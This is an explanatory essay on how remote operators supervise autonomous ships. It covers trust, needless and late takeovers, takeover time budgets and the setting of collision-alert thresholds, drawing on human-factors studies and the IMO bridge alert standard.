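Operators with no special knowledge of the area may take control because they don't trust the ship. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) reports that captains and mates on Norwegian ships are worried about safety, and describes a study that found 12 reasons for their low confidence in automation. This evidence makes mistrust a plausible explanation, but it doesn't show how often a sceptical captain would override a good plan.

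Trust also changes during a single encounter. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance scenarios* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), 26 people with varying maritime experience watched simulated autonomous ships avoid a vessel approaching from starboard, as in the ferry example. Their trust rose gradually while the ship sailed normally, fell sharply while it chose and carried out its manoeuvre, then partly recovered. Trust was higher when the ship followed the COLREGs and acted at a suitable time, and lower when it acted very early or at the last moment.

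If remote operators react in the same way, they trust the ship least just when they have to decide whether to intervene. A questionnaire before the watch would miss this. The participants only observed, so we cannot tell whether the drop in trust would have led them to take control. Some of the drop may be sensible, since a ship avoiding another vessel needs closer attention than one in empty water. Song (2025), in *Human-MASS Interaction in Decision-Making for Safety and Efficiency*, writes that a lack of trust may lead to unnecessary interventions, but gives this as a reason for studying trust and does not measure the effect.

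Song and colleagues cite research on people and robots in which failures damaged trust more than reliable behaviour built it, particularly in high-risk settings. An operator who has seen one bad plan may therefore override many good ones. Other work they cite found that some people adjust their trust rationally to a machine's behaviour, some have trust that fluctuates, and some remain distrustful. A centre therefore can't assume that the same explanation or training will work for every operator.

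### A plan the operator cannot follow, or would not have chosen

The Storfjorden participants tended to take control when they could not explain a proposal. One participant in the BOAUT interviews, who had missed the breakdown, may have had a similar reaction. This participant was happy with the ship's new route through an empty strait. When the interviewer asked what would be required if other ships were there, the participant said that it would become difficult and that you would have to pilot the ship, then softened this to "or at least monitor". The question was hypothetical, and the ship did have a fault, so taking control might have been right.

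An operator may also understand the plan fully and still prefer another. The COLREGs leave room for such preferences, and some navigators like to turn earlier and more widely than others. No study of ships appears to have separated this preference from mistrust, but research on the timing of manoeuvres shows how a disagreement could arise.

Much collision-avoidance software acts when a measure of risk crosses a fixed limit. *Modeling the decision-making trigger for autonomous ship collision avoidance* (2026) criticises this approach because the measurements fluctuate from moment to moment, which makes the trigger unstable, and because people do not decide by such a simple comparison. It proposes a drift-diffusion model instead, a type of model from psychology in which noisy evidence adds up until there is enough for a decision. An operator who has watched another ship's bearing stay nearly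 constant for three minutes may feel sure that it is time to turn a minute before the risk measure reaches the software's limit, even if the software would make the same turn. Operators might have less reason to take over from a ship that timed its manoeuvres more like a person, though this remains to be tested.

Waiting is also uncomfortable for people who are used to being active. The VTS operators in the BOAUT interviews described themselves as very active, always asking follow-up questions and giving feedback. A remote operator with the same habits may have to watch a countdown and do nothing. The discomfort also arises with road vehicles. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* reports an experiment in which people watched automated vehicles that stopped for a while and then drove on, and a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions.

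A centre could partly tell these causes apart from what the operator did after taking control. An operator who carried out the ship's own manoeuvre a minute early probably did not want to wait. One who chose a different but equally safe manoeuvre more likely just preferred it. One who turned the opposite way from the ship's plan may have misunderstood the plan or the traffic. An operator who took over because of something the ship could not know, such as a fisherman's habits, should be able to say what it was. The causes also need different remedies, since a better display will not help an operator who understood the plan but disliked it.

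### What a needless takeover costs

Taking control needlessly can make a safe encounter worse even if the operator steers sensibly. Suppose the ferry's operator takes control just as the software is about to turn, spends 60 seconds assessing the situation, and then makes the same 40-degree turn. The ferry passes the coaster at 0.35 miles instead of 0.46. With a 20-second delay, it passes at 0.42 miles.

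Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, used expert knowledge to estimate how long an operator needs to take control of an ocean-going merchant ship safely. There is some experimental evidence for the effect of time pressure. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, 32 gamers and navigators had either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. According to Christensen and colleagues' summary, the time available materially affected how takeovers went, and they went worse without a decision support system.

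The operator also takes over a situation that someone or something else has set up. One BOAUT participant, talking about piloting, described a ship with a very clean chart display passing to a colleague with completely different preferences. If something then goes wrong and the ship leaves familiar water, the colleague needs detailed depths and has to understand the system quickly under stress. A remote operator faces the same difficulty with a display laid out for monitoring. Asplund and Ulfvengren add that a partly broken autonomy system could burden the operator with contradictory control inputs. Unless the operator finishes the voyage by hand, control also has to pass back to the software, which must then plan from wherever the operator left the ship.

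While an operator controls one ship, nobody may be watching the others. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) thinks one operator will probably oversee several ships on long ocean crossings. In the 32-participant experiment, people did worse with three vessels than with one.

In the earlier example, Anna took control needlessly 792 times in 2,000 encounters, and Bjørn did so 99 times. Suppose that each of them watches three ships and that a needless takeover lasts ten minutes. Anna then leaves her other two ships unwatched for 132 hours, and Bjørn for 16.5. If each ship has an encounter every two hours, and one in 100 is dangerous as before, one or two dangerous encounters would probably occur on Anna's other ships during that time. This is a real drawback, but alone it doesn't outweigh the seven extra dangerous encounters that she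 catches.

### Is caution cheap at sea?

There is a good case for preferring to employ Anna. Ships are slow, there is usually plenty of room, and a needless takeover normally delays a ship by a few minutes, while a missed danger can lead to its loss. Halving the ferry's speed adds four minutes to its trip and gives the coaster more room, and many operators would be right to do it if they were uneasy.

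The objection is weaker when the cautious act is to take full control. Anna catches seven more dangerous encounters than Bjørn, but she also takes control needlessly 693 more times. If 1% of those extra takeovers create a danger as serious as the ones she prevents, they cancel her advantage. In the hardest Storfjorden scenario for over-intervention, two of five needless takeovers led to close-quarters situations. That figure comes from a handful of students in a deliberately difficult encounter. The rate in ordinary traffic must be far lower, but nobody has shown that it is below 1%. Until someone does, "take control if in doubt" is a poor standing order for a ship that could slow down instead.

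Frequent takeovers might also help operators keep their skills, and an operator who has not steered for months may not be a reliable safeguard in an emergency. But a needless takeover usually gives practice only in handling an easy situation, and the operator may learn nothing from it. The two Storfjorden participants who ended up in close quarters did not notice, and repeating the exercise without feedback might only have made them more confident. A centre can provide better practice in a simulator, or schedule takeovers in open water while a colleague watches the other ships. It should log these scheduled takeovers separately so that they don't count as over-intervention.

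## Why operators dismiss real warnings or act too late

An operator who doesn't intervene in a dangerous plan may not have noticed the danger, may have noticed a warning but judged it false, or may have believed the warning but run out of time. These failures can look alike in an accident report, because in each case the ship kept to its unsafe plan, but they need different remedies. A louder alert may help an operator who was looking elsewhere, but it won't persuade one who has stopped believing alerts, and it is little use to one who needs three minutes to understand the traffic but has only two.

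In practice the delays add up. Take the ferry whose faulty software had dropped the coaster. To pass at 0.3 miles or more, the operator has about three and a half minutes to start the turn, so:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide and act ≤ 3.5 minutes

An operator who looks up after one minute, spends two working out the traffic and hesitates for 30 seconds acts just in time. If any of these steps took a minute longer, the ferry would pass at 0.2 miles. A centre can often find out where the delay occurred if it records when the alert sounded, when the operator opened that ship's display, and when they took control.

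### Not noticing

Attention drifts when people monitor a system that almost never needs their intervention. An operator who looks away for five minutes usually finds that it made no difference, and so comes to believe that looking away is safe.

Some conventional vessels already have this problem. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers*, Hueting and Schraagen describe dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls a vessel's propellers and thrusters to hold it in place or move it along a set path. The operator has no direct need to know the state of every component until something fails. They then have to take over quickly, when they may have lost track of what the system was doing.

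Lynch's *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* points out that operators on shore lack the physical cues they would have on board, and so depend more on the technology. On a bridge, a change in engine noise or the heel of the ship in a turn can alert an officer who is looking the other way. Man and Persson studied the difficulties of running electric ferries from shore, including loss of vigilance during long passive monitoring and the risk of mixing up information from different vessels. They note that much of the research is still conceptual.

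In a simulator experiment, 32 people supervised an autonomous ferry that at one point had a gorilla among its passengers. Half of them did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 16 had looked directly at it. The number of ferries they supervised affected whether they noticed the gorilla, but it made no difference whether they had been watching for 5 minutes or 30, or whether they were navigators or computer gamers.

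Boredom therefore can't be the only reason people miss things. People busy with one task can overlook whatever doesn't belong to it, even early in a watch. The 50% figure is a poor guide to how often operators would miss a coaster, because operators are looking for ships, whereas the participants weren't looking for a gorilla. It is more relevant to signs of danger that nobody told operators to look for, such as a flag marking divers. The result also limits what a centre can learn from eye tracking, since a record of where an operator looked doesn't show what they noticed.

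### Judging a real warning false

The usual explanation for dismissed warnings is learned distrust. Because few encounters need an intervention, even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Checking a false alarm takes time and turns up nothing, so after enough of them an operator checks less thoroughly and eventually dismisses that kind of alert at a glance. The habit is hard to correct because dismissing an alert seldom has visible consequences. Even when the danger is real, the other ship will often turn away in time, and the operator may take this as more evidence that the alert was false.

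The mechanism is plausible for ships, but the ship experiments described here can't confirm it. In Storfjorden, each participant responded to only eight red flags, and none experienced weeks of false ones.

Operators can also dismiss a warning the first time they see it, as some of Asplund and Ulfvengren's practitioners did. They made this mistake because they trusted the ship, so fewer false alarms would not have prevented it.

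Other warnings are true but don't help. Wróbel and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge of conventional merchant ships by a junior officer, and 37 of them described how the handover went in their most stressful case. Ten of the 37 rated the junior officer's handover less than fully effective, while 19 gave that rating to the messages and alarms from bridge equipment, including 11 who called them ineffective. The captains were rating usefulness, so their answers don't show that they disbelieved the alarms. A remote operator who takes over from software has no junior officer to explain the situation and depends entirely on the kind of messages these captains often found unhelpful.

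An operator who believes a warning may still hold back out of concern about the consequences of intervening. *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* (Aarset, 2026) reports on two Norwegian researchers who ask whether penalties for taking control could influence safety decisions.

### Rebuilding the picture

An operator who turns to a ship from another task has to work out which vessels matter, where they are heading, who must give way, what the autonomy system has planned, and whether its sensors are working. Some of this takes time. A nearly constant bearing to an approaching ship is the classic sign of a collision course, but the operator has to watch for a while to see that the bearing is constant. In the ferry example, the coaster's bearing changes by less than half a degree in the first minute and by about two degrees in three minutes. The CPA shows the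 risk of collision sooner, but not whether the ferry is about to turn.

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* describes the Norwegian experiment, which tested how 32 participants coped when time was short. Veitch, Alsos, Cheng and colleagues compared navigators with gamers and varied the monitoring time (5 or 30 minutes), the number of vessels (one or three), the time available (20 or 60 seconds) and whether participants had a decision support system. The number of vessels, the time available and decision support affected performance as already described. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. A 2023 preprint of the paper had reported an advantage for gamers when skill was considered together with the number of vessels and decision support, but the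 published version doesn't repeat that claim, so the claim is a poor basis for hiring decisions.

### Two boats in a canal

The best source for the size of these effects is *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024). It analyses collision scenarios from what appears to be the same experiment, so its findings are not independent confirmation.

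The participants supervised a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, a passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The ferry was 8.4 metres long and moved at 3 knots. The other boats were 7 metres long and moved at about 5 knots. When the first boat came within 40 metres, the ferry detected it and slowed to a stop to let it pass. This put the ferry on a collision course with a second boat, which would hit it unless the participant took control.

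The researchers set the time available by changing where the second boat started. At 5 knots, 20 seconds is about 50 metres of travel and 60 seconds is about 150. In half the conditions, a message asked the participant to take over. Cheng and colleagues call this a pre-warning, though it appeared only when the dangerous situation began.

The table shows the share of participants who took control too late, meaning that the boats had already collided.

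| Time available and task | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, one ferry in light traffic | 0% | 25% |
| 20 seconds, three ferries in heavy traffic | 25% | 100% |
| 60 seconds, either task | 0% | 0% |

If each condition counts equally, 37.5% of the participants who had 20 seconds to act were late, and none of those who had 60 seconds were. The share was 31% with three ferries and 6% with one ferry, and likewise 31% without a warning and 6% with a warning. All three factors had statistically significant effects on lateness. Monitoring time had no statistically significant effect, and there was almost no difference between seafarers and gamers.

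When operators had 20 seconds to take over, the warning cut the share of late takeovers from 62.5% to 12.5%. When they had 60 seconds, nobody was late, with or without the warning.

These figures are rough. Every share in the table is a multiple of a quarter, so some conditions may have had only four runs. If all four takeovers in a condition were late, the true rate could be as low as 47%, at the 95% confidence used earlier. If 16 people had 60 seconds and none was late, the true rate could still be as high as 17%. The harder task also combined more ferries with more traffic, so we can't separate their effects.

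We also can't learn much from the study about warnings that operators don't notice or don't believe. The researchers made sure that participants could see and hear the warning, required them to keep watching the screens, and gave only real warnings. Operators at work may be looking elsewhere, and earlier false alarms may make them doubt a real warning.

### From the runs to error probabilities

Cheng and colleagues used these results to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a probability that depends on the items leading into it. They drew an arrow from a factor to a measure of performance wherever a statistical test found a significant effect. They then calculated the probabilities from the runs. For example, the probability of a timely takeover with 20 seconds, one ferry and a warning is the share of runs in that condition with a timely takeover.

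The network can then answer questions in both directions. With the harder task, and every other factor evenly split, the probability of failing to take control in time is:

(0.25 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.31

The four numbers are the late shares for that task with and without a warning, first at 20 seconds and then at 60. The same calculation over all eight conditions gives 0.19. If an operator both fails to take over in time and fails in the manoeuvring, the network gives a probability of 1 that they had only 20 seconds, 0.85 that they had the harder task, and 0.75 that they had no warning.

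The 0.19 depends on the researchers' assumption that half of all dangerous encounters leave 20 seconds and half leave 60. They did not take that split from real traffic, so the figure is unsuitable as an in-service error rate for approving a ship. The network is more useful as a template that designers can fill in with the frequencies and results for their own ship.

Operators who took control before a collision often did so when a boat was already too close. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still more than a minimum distance away, defined as the combined length of the two vessels, or about 15 metres. The probability of an adequate takeover was 0.69 when operators had 60 seconds and 0.20 when they had 20.

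The manoeuvring that followed was mostly poor. The network's probabilities are 0.12 for adequate manoeuvring, 0.75 for inadequate manoeuvring and 0.13 for a collision. The standard for "adequate" was strict, since participants had to stay clear of both boats and report in an interview that they had followed a strategy. But ten runs ended in a collision before the participant took control, and three more ended in one afterwards, so a logged takeover doesn't mean that the operator had the situation under control.

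Among people who took control before a collision, those who had monitored for longer were more likely to then stay clear of both boats, although boredom should have had the opposite effect. With 20 seconds, half of those who had monitored for 30 minutes stayed clear, compared with none of those who had monitored for 5 minutes. With 60 seconds, the shares were a third and a quarter. These groups were very small and exclude people who had already collided, so the difference may mean nothing. Thirty minutes is also short compared with a watch of several hours, so the experiment gives no reason to think that long watches are harmless.

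Cheng and colleagues suggest giving operators suitable activities to keep them alert. They took the idea from research on automated cars and didn't test it. A centre that tries it should choose tasks the operator can drop immediately, and should not assume that supervising more ships would keep the operator alert.

### Minutes on a merchant ship

The captains' answers suggest much longer times than the canal experiment. Wróbel and colleagues treated a conventional ship as autonomous from the master's point of view, because it sails without the master's involvement until a junior officer calls, and the master then has to find out what is happening and take charge. Of the 47 respondents, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times in their careers.

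The 47 captains estimated that reaching the bridge and understanding the situation takes 2.9 minutes on average in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine conditions. Nine of them said five minutes for an emergency, and the longest such estimate was ten. At 18 knots, a container ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

The masters also reported that, on average, they needed 3.2 minutes in their most recent emergency and had 10.3. In their most stressful one, they needed 3.1 and had 8.1. These averages leave a comfortable margin, but an individual master could still have had less time than needed. Collision avoidance was the most common subject of the most stressful calls, even though masters have handled such situations many times. Wróbel and colleagues think this may mean that junior officers called them too late.

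The survey relies on memory, and its sample is too small to represent the world's captains. The three-minute estimate also includes an unknown amount of time spent walking to the bridge, and could be considerably shorter without it.

Three minutes is still nine times the shorter period in the canal experiment and three times the longer one. But the canal participants were already watching the traffic, in a small area with slow boats, while the captains arrived knowing almost nothing. A remote operator with several ships is somewhere in between, seated at the controls but perhaps thinking about another vessel, and neither source measured that case.

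A remote operator who needed 60 seconds from the ferry's first alert to get ready would have plenty of time to turn. One who needed 2.9 minutes would have about half a minute left before the deadline, and one who needed five minutes would pass the coaster at 0.15 miles. At the captains' routine pace of 6.1 minutes, the operator would be ready just after the ships had met.

A designer should therefore measure, in the centre itself, how long operators need to take over when they start out busy with another ship, and should design for the slow operators. Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition for handovers depends on the slowest operator, so allowing an average time of three minutes is not enough if some operators need five.

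### Too early to justify, too late to manage

An operator who acts sooner has less information to act on. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, analysed this problem for future air traffic management under what they call management by exception, where the controller leaves aircraft to manage themselves and steps in only when something goes wrong. Early on, the controller has little evidence that intervention is necessary, because the situation may still resolve itself, but waiting for clear evidence means taking over in the middle of a difficult and perhaps worsening situation.

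Operators still face the dilemma of when to intervene if software flags the exceptions for them. According to Dekker and Woods, such software moves the decision about what counts as an exception into a device, which typically flags it too early or too late. Their work concerns aircraft, which can't stop and wait as many ships can, but the same reasoning applies to ships.

The ferry's operator faces the dilemma in the first two minutes, when a working ferry and a faulty one look the same. Taking control immediately would be over-intervention if the software were working. The first real evidence of a fault is the ferry's failure to turn after two minutes, which the operator can recognize only if they know when the turn was due. If the operator starts to study the traffic only then, and needs three minutes, the ferry turns after five and passes at 0.15 miles. The operator acts too late in this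 case, even though they were right to wait for good grounds before taking control.

### Whether earlier alerts help

Earlier alerts give operators more time to act but, as the Storfjorden researchers recognised, also produce more false alarms. If operators respond by dismissing alerts, they will still intervene too little, this time because they ignore warnings rather than because they act late. The canal experiment can't show whether earlier alerts are worthwhile overall, because it measured the benefit of true warnings but not the harm from false ones.

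The result depends partly on what the operator has to do when the alert comes. Suppose the ferry's first alert requires the operator only to look at the crossing. The operator spends the first two minutes understanding the traffic, sees that the expected turn hasn't happened, and needs another 30 seconds to take control and turn the ferry. The ferry then passes at 0.4 miles. The early alert helped because the operator could assess the traffic while evidence was still coming in, without having to make an early decision.

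This works only if operators have time to look. Suppose an operator monitors three ships and each alert takes two minutes of attention. If each ship has an encounter every two hours, alerts take up three minutes of each hour. In a busy fjord, where each ship has an encounter every ten minutes, they take up 36 minutes, and some will overlap. An operator in that position will start skipping alerts that look routine, such as one for a coaster crossing from starboard.

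The centre could also give the operator better evidence sooner. If a display shows the traffic in the ship's plan, an operator who notices that the coaster is missing has good grounds to act six minutes before the ships meet. That largely removes the dilemma for this fault. But no display can give early evidence of a danger that doesn't exist yet, such as a group of kayakers who will lose their nerve and turn back in three minutes.

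For those dangers, a speed order needs less justification than taking control, and it can still work fairly late. If the ferry's operator has only a suspicion after three minutes and orders half speed, the ferry passes about 0.3 miles behind the coaster, assuming it slows at once. A loaded container ship takes far longer to slow down, so its operator would have to give the order much earlier, when there is less reason to give it.

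## Setting the threshold at which the system alerts the operator

An alerting system has to decide from uncertain evidence whether to alert the operator, and its designer chooses how much evidence is enough. Suppose the software gives every encounter a danger score and sounds an alert when the score is above a threshold. Signal detection theory describes how well such a threshold can separate encounters in which the ship's plan is safe from those in which it is unsafe. Unsafe encounters tend to score higher, but the scores overlap. A safe crossing can score high because the ships will pass close together, and an unsafe one can score low because the other boat has not yet turned.

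The hit rate, H, is the share of unsafe encounters that trigger an alert. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe encounters that trigger one. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the system misses fewer unsafe encounters but gives more false alarms.

Only better evidence can reduce misses and false alarms together. The usual measure of how well a system tells the two groups apart is d′ ("d prime"), the distance between their average scores in standard deviations. If the scores in each group follow normal curves of equal width, then:

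d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A system with a 95% hit rate and 5% false alarms has a d′ of 3.29. One with an 80% hit rate and 1% false alarms has a d′ of 3.17, so it is nearly the same system with a higher threshold. A 95% hit rate with only 1% false alarms needs a d′ of 3.97, which the designer can't reach by adjusting the threshold, only with better sensors or better predictions.

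### When danger is likely enough to act

Let p be the probability that the ship's plan is unsafe, C_false the cost of a needless intervention and C_miss the cost of a missed one. An operator who intervenes pays C_false if the plan was safe, which is an average cost of (1 − p) × C_false. One who holds back pays p × C_miss on average. Intervening is cheaper when:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to:

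p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed intervention does 50 times as much harm as a needless one, the operator should take control whenever the probability that intervention is needed exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. When the probability is just above this threshold, most interventions will be needless, but taking control will still do less harm on average than not taking it.

The threshold depends heavily on the costs, which are invented here. If a miss is 10 times as costly as a needless takeover, the threshold is 9%, and if it is 200 times as costly, the threshold is 0.5%. If 1% of needless takeovers led to something as costly as a miss, C_false would rise from 1 to 1.5 and the threshold to 2.9%. An operator who is penalized for taking control would set the threshold higher still.

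The rule also assumes that intervening removes the danger. If a takeover came so late that it prevented only half of the losses, the benefit of acting would halve and the threshold would nearly double, to 3.8%.

An alert needs a lower threshold than a takeover because a false alert takes only some of the operator's attention. If looking at an encounter does a tenth as much harm as a needless takeover, and the operator who looks always makes the right decision, an alert is worthwhile when the probability that a takeover is needed exceeds about 0.2%. But this calculation treats each alert separately. A hundred needless alerts may do more than a hundred times the harm of one, because they change how the operator responds to the next.

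### A thousand encounters

In this invented example, 5 of 1,000 encounters are unsafe, and the designer can choose between the two settings above.

| | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Alerts for the 5 unsafe encounters | 4.75 | 4 |
| Alerts for the 995 safe encounters | 49.75 | 9.95 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 29% |
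| Share of real alerts that operators heed (assumed) | 60% | 90% |
| Share of all unsafe encounters caught | 57% | 72% |

Because there are 199 safe encounters for every unsafe one, a false-alarm rate of 5% means that ten out of eleven alerts are false. The less sensitive setting produces about a quarter as many alerts. It gives no alert for one unsafe encounter in five, but the system and operator together catch more unsafe encounters than they do with the more sensitive setting.

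This result depends on the assumption that operators heed a smaller share of real alerts at the sensitive setting. If they heeded the same share at both settings, the sensitive one would always catch more. If operators heed 90% of real alerts at the less sensitive setting, the two settings catch the same number when operators heed 76% at the sensitive one. A designer therefore needs to know whether operators heed less than 76% of real alerts when only 9% of alerts are real. Nobody appears to have measured this for remote operators of ships.

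Under the cost rule, the fact that most alerts are false should not make an operator less willing to intervene. If an unnecessary intervention costs 1 and a missed danger costs 50, intervening is justified whenever the probability of danger is above about 2%. At a probability of 9%, an operator who could learn nothing more about an encounter should therefore intervene at every alert. An operator can usually learn more by looking, and may then be right to leave the ship alone, but should look before dismissing an alert.

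The example also assumes that operators never find a danger without an alert. If they do find some, the less sensitive setting benefits more, because it misses more dangers and so leaves more for operators to find.

### Compliance and reliance

In papers from 2001 and 2004, the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer separated two responses to an alerting system. Compliance is acting when the system sounds an alert, and reliance is relaxing when it is silent. In principle, each should depend on a different kind of error. False alarms should reduce compliance because they make alerts less informative, and misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less informative. An operator who relies less on the system gives more attention to watching the traffic directly.

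*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether compliance and reliance are separate. It is a general study of alarms, and its participants were 32 American undergraduates. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when its value left a safe range. This happened in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no aid. The other three had voice alerts, one perfect, one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses. The two imperfect alerts were each right in 60% of trials, and participants knew which kind of error to expect.

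| | Perfect alert | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that were real | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Real alerts that participants acted on | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Average response time after a real alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| False alerts that participants acted on | none occurred | 35% | none occurred |
| Failures without an alert that participants found | none occurred | none occurred | 95% |

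People with the false-alarm-prone alert took about four times as long to respond to a real alert as people with the perfect one, and longer than people with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds. Dixon and colleagues infer that people with the false-alarm-prone alert were checking the gauge before agreeing with it. This group also did worse at the joystick task than people with the perfect alert, even in trials when the alert was silent and they could safely have ignored the gauge. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

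Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. The gauge task supports this, since the false-alarm group was slower and less accurate than the miss group. At the joystick, the two groups did not differ statistically significantly. The shares in the table also imply that the groups found similar proportions of all failures, 93% for the false-alarm group and about 96% for the miss group. With about eight people in each group, such small differences could be chance.

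These figures cast doubt on the assumption in the invented example. If operators heeded 93% of real alerts at the sensitive setting and all of them at the less sensitive one, they would catch 88% of unsafe encounters at the sensitive setting and 80% at the less sensitive one. They would catch more at the less sensitive setting, however, if they also found by themselves more than about 56% of the dangers that triggered no alert. The participants found nearly all the failures that triggered no alert, but they had only one gauge to check and expected a failure in every second trial.

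An alert that is right 56% of the time is also much more believable than one that is right 9% of the time. Checking the gauge took just over a second, but a remote operator who checks the traffic before responding may need minutes. On a ship, that delay might do more harm than dismissing the alert outright.

### Later evidence on false alarms

Researchers have not settled why false alarms affect reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest either that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so damage trust in the whole system, or that the many alerts interrupted the other task. These explanations fit an earlier eye-tracking experiment with a simulated drone, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, in which Wickens, Dixon and colleagues found that frequent false alarms drew people's eyes towards the raw data and away from their other tasks.

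Other laboratory results differ on how separate compliance and reliance are. When people searched aerial photographs for weapons, false alarms and misses each weakened both responses, though false alarms mainly affected compliance and misses mainly affected reliance. When people looked for a digit in blurred images, with an aid that made both kinds of error, more misses left compliance unchanged, but more false alarms reduced reliance. False alarms therefore reduced reliance in both tasks, although by definition they would be expected to affect only compliance.

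Frequent false alarms don't always make professionals ignore real ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 conflict alerts at American control centres, about 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded to them later. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They were following the traffic continuously, so they could judge an alert against what they already knew. An operator on shore who waits for alerts while busy with another ship lacks that knowledge, and is more likely to judge an alert by how reliable earlier ones were.

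Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review of earlier experiments found that an aid less than about 70% reliable tended to be worse than none. That figure is a poor guide for ships because reliability in such experiments usually means accuracy, which depends on the base rate. In the invented example, the sensitive setting is 95% accurate, but only 9% of its alerts are real.

### The alarm and the operator as two detectors

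Robert Sorkin and David Woods analysed this arrangement in *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985). They treated an alarm and the person who responds to it as two detectors, where the second examines what the first has passed on. If the operator looks only at encounters with an alert, and acts on a share h of the real ones and a share f of the false ones, then:

Combined hit rate = H × h

Combined false-alarm rate = F × f

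If an operator with the sensitive setting acts on 90% of real alerts and 20% of false ones, the system and operator together intervene in 86% of unsafe encounters and 1% of safe ones. The operator rejects four out of five false alarms, along with one in ten real ones, but can't catch a danger that the system missed. This is the usual argument for setting a low alert threshold and letting a person sort the alerts.

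The threshold is hard to set because h and f depend on H and F. An operator who sees mostly false alerts demands more evidence before acting, so lowering the alarm's threshold can raise the operator's. Sorkin and Woods therefore argued that the best threshold for an alarm on its own may be a bad one for the alarm and operator together.

In the invented example, a needless takeover costs 1 unit and a missed danger costs 50. If the operator took control at every alert and at no other time, the best threshold would be a middle setting with about 89% hits and 2% false alarms. The total cost would be 47 units per 1,000 encounters, compared with 62 at the sensitive setting and 60 at the less sensitive one. Now suppose operators check each alert and reject all the false ones, but heed only 75% of the real ones at the middle setting, halfway between the 60% and 90% assumed for the other two. Missed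 dangers then cost 83 units at the middle setting and 70 at the less sensitive one, so the less sensitive setting is better.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that the software and the operator make mistakes independently. If both depend on the same radar picture, heavy rain can cause both to make errors at the same time, and the second check catches fewer errors than the formula predicts.

### CPA and TCPA limits

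A ship's radar usually sounds a collision alert when the CPA and the TCPA are both below limits set by the user. With limits of 0.5 miles and six minutes, the coaster crossing ahead of the autonomous ferry would trigger an alert at once. The alert would continue even after the ferry turned correctly, because the two ships would pass 0.46 miles apart. With a CPA limit of 0.4 miles, the alert would stop once the ferry had turned. Before the turn, however, no CPA limit can distinguish the working ferry from the faulty one, because both have the same CPA.

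A calculation that followed the ferry's planned track would give 0.46 miles for the working ferry and 0.05 miles for the faulty one, so any limit between the two, such as 0.3 miles, would trigger an alert only for the fault. This would improve d′, whereas most changes to the limits only move the threshold. It works only if the calculation takes the coaster's position from the radar rather than from the planning software's list of traffic. If the coaster is missing from both, no alert will sound, which will wrongly reassure the operator.

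A longer TCPA limit alerts the operator earlier, but on weaker evidence. If the coaster's measured course is wrong by three degrees, its predicted position is off by about 0.05 miles after six minutes and 0.09 after twelve. The coaster also has twice as long to turn. The scores of safe and unsafe encounters therefore overlap more.

A needless change of speed does little harm in open water but may put the ship in another vessel's way in a narrow channel, which can justify different alert limits in the two places. The base rate of danger also varies by location, so the same limit corresponds to a different probability of danger. A CPA of 0.3 miles may be routine among ferries in a fjord but a reason for concern in mid-ocean.

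### The priority classes in the bridge alert standard

A system can have several thresholds, each triggering a more intrusive alert than the last. IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) recommends four alert priorities for ships' bridge equipment installed from July 2014. An emergency alarm means immediate danger to people or the ship. An alarm means that the bridge team must act immediately to avoid a hazard. A warning means that a condition is not immediately hazardous but may become so, and a caution means that a condition needs more than ordinary attention. Cautions are silent, warnings sound briefly, and alarms sound until someone acknowledges them or the condition ends, though the crew can silence them temporarily.

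This fits the cost rule, since a silent caution takes less attention than an alarm and so can have a lower threshold. But the classes rank alerts by urgency rather than probability. A grounding that is almost certain in 30 minutes and a 2% chance of a collision in three minutes both matter to an operator, and the standard has no rule for comparing them.

An unacknowledged warning must sound again or become an alarm within five minutes. The ferry's operator had about three and a half minutes to start a turn that would clear the coaster by 0.3 miles. If the first alert were only a warning and the system used the full five minutes, the repeated warning or alarm would come too late for the operator to start that turn.

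The IMO standard on alerts puts danger of collision in a category for which the crew needs information from the equipment that raised the alert. These alerts should sound only at that equipment's workstation. In a shore centre, this implies that a collision alert should bring up the traffic picture, because the operator can't judge the danger from a line in a message list. Under the standard, each situation should also raise no more than one alert where practicable. The standard doesn't limit false alarms or the number of alerts per officer, so a manufacturer can comply with it and still overload the crew.

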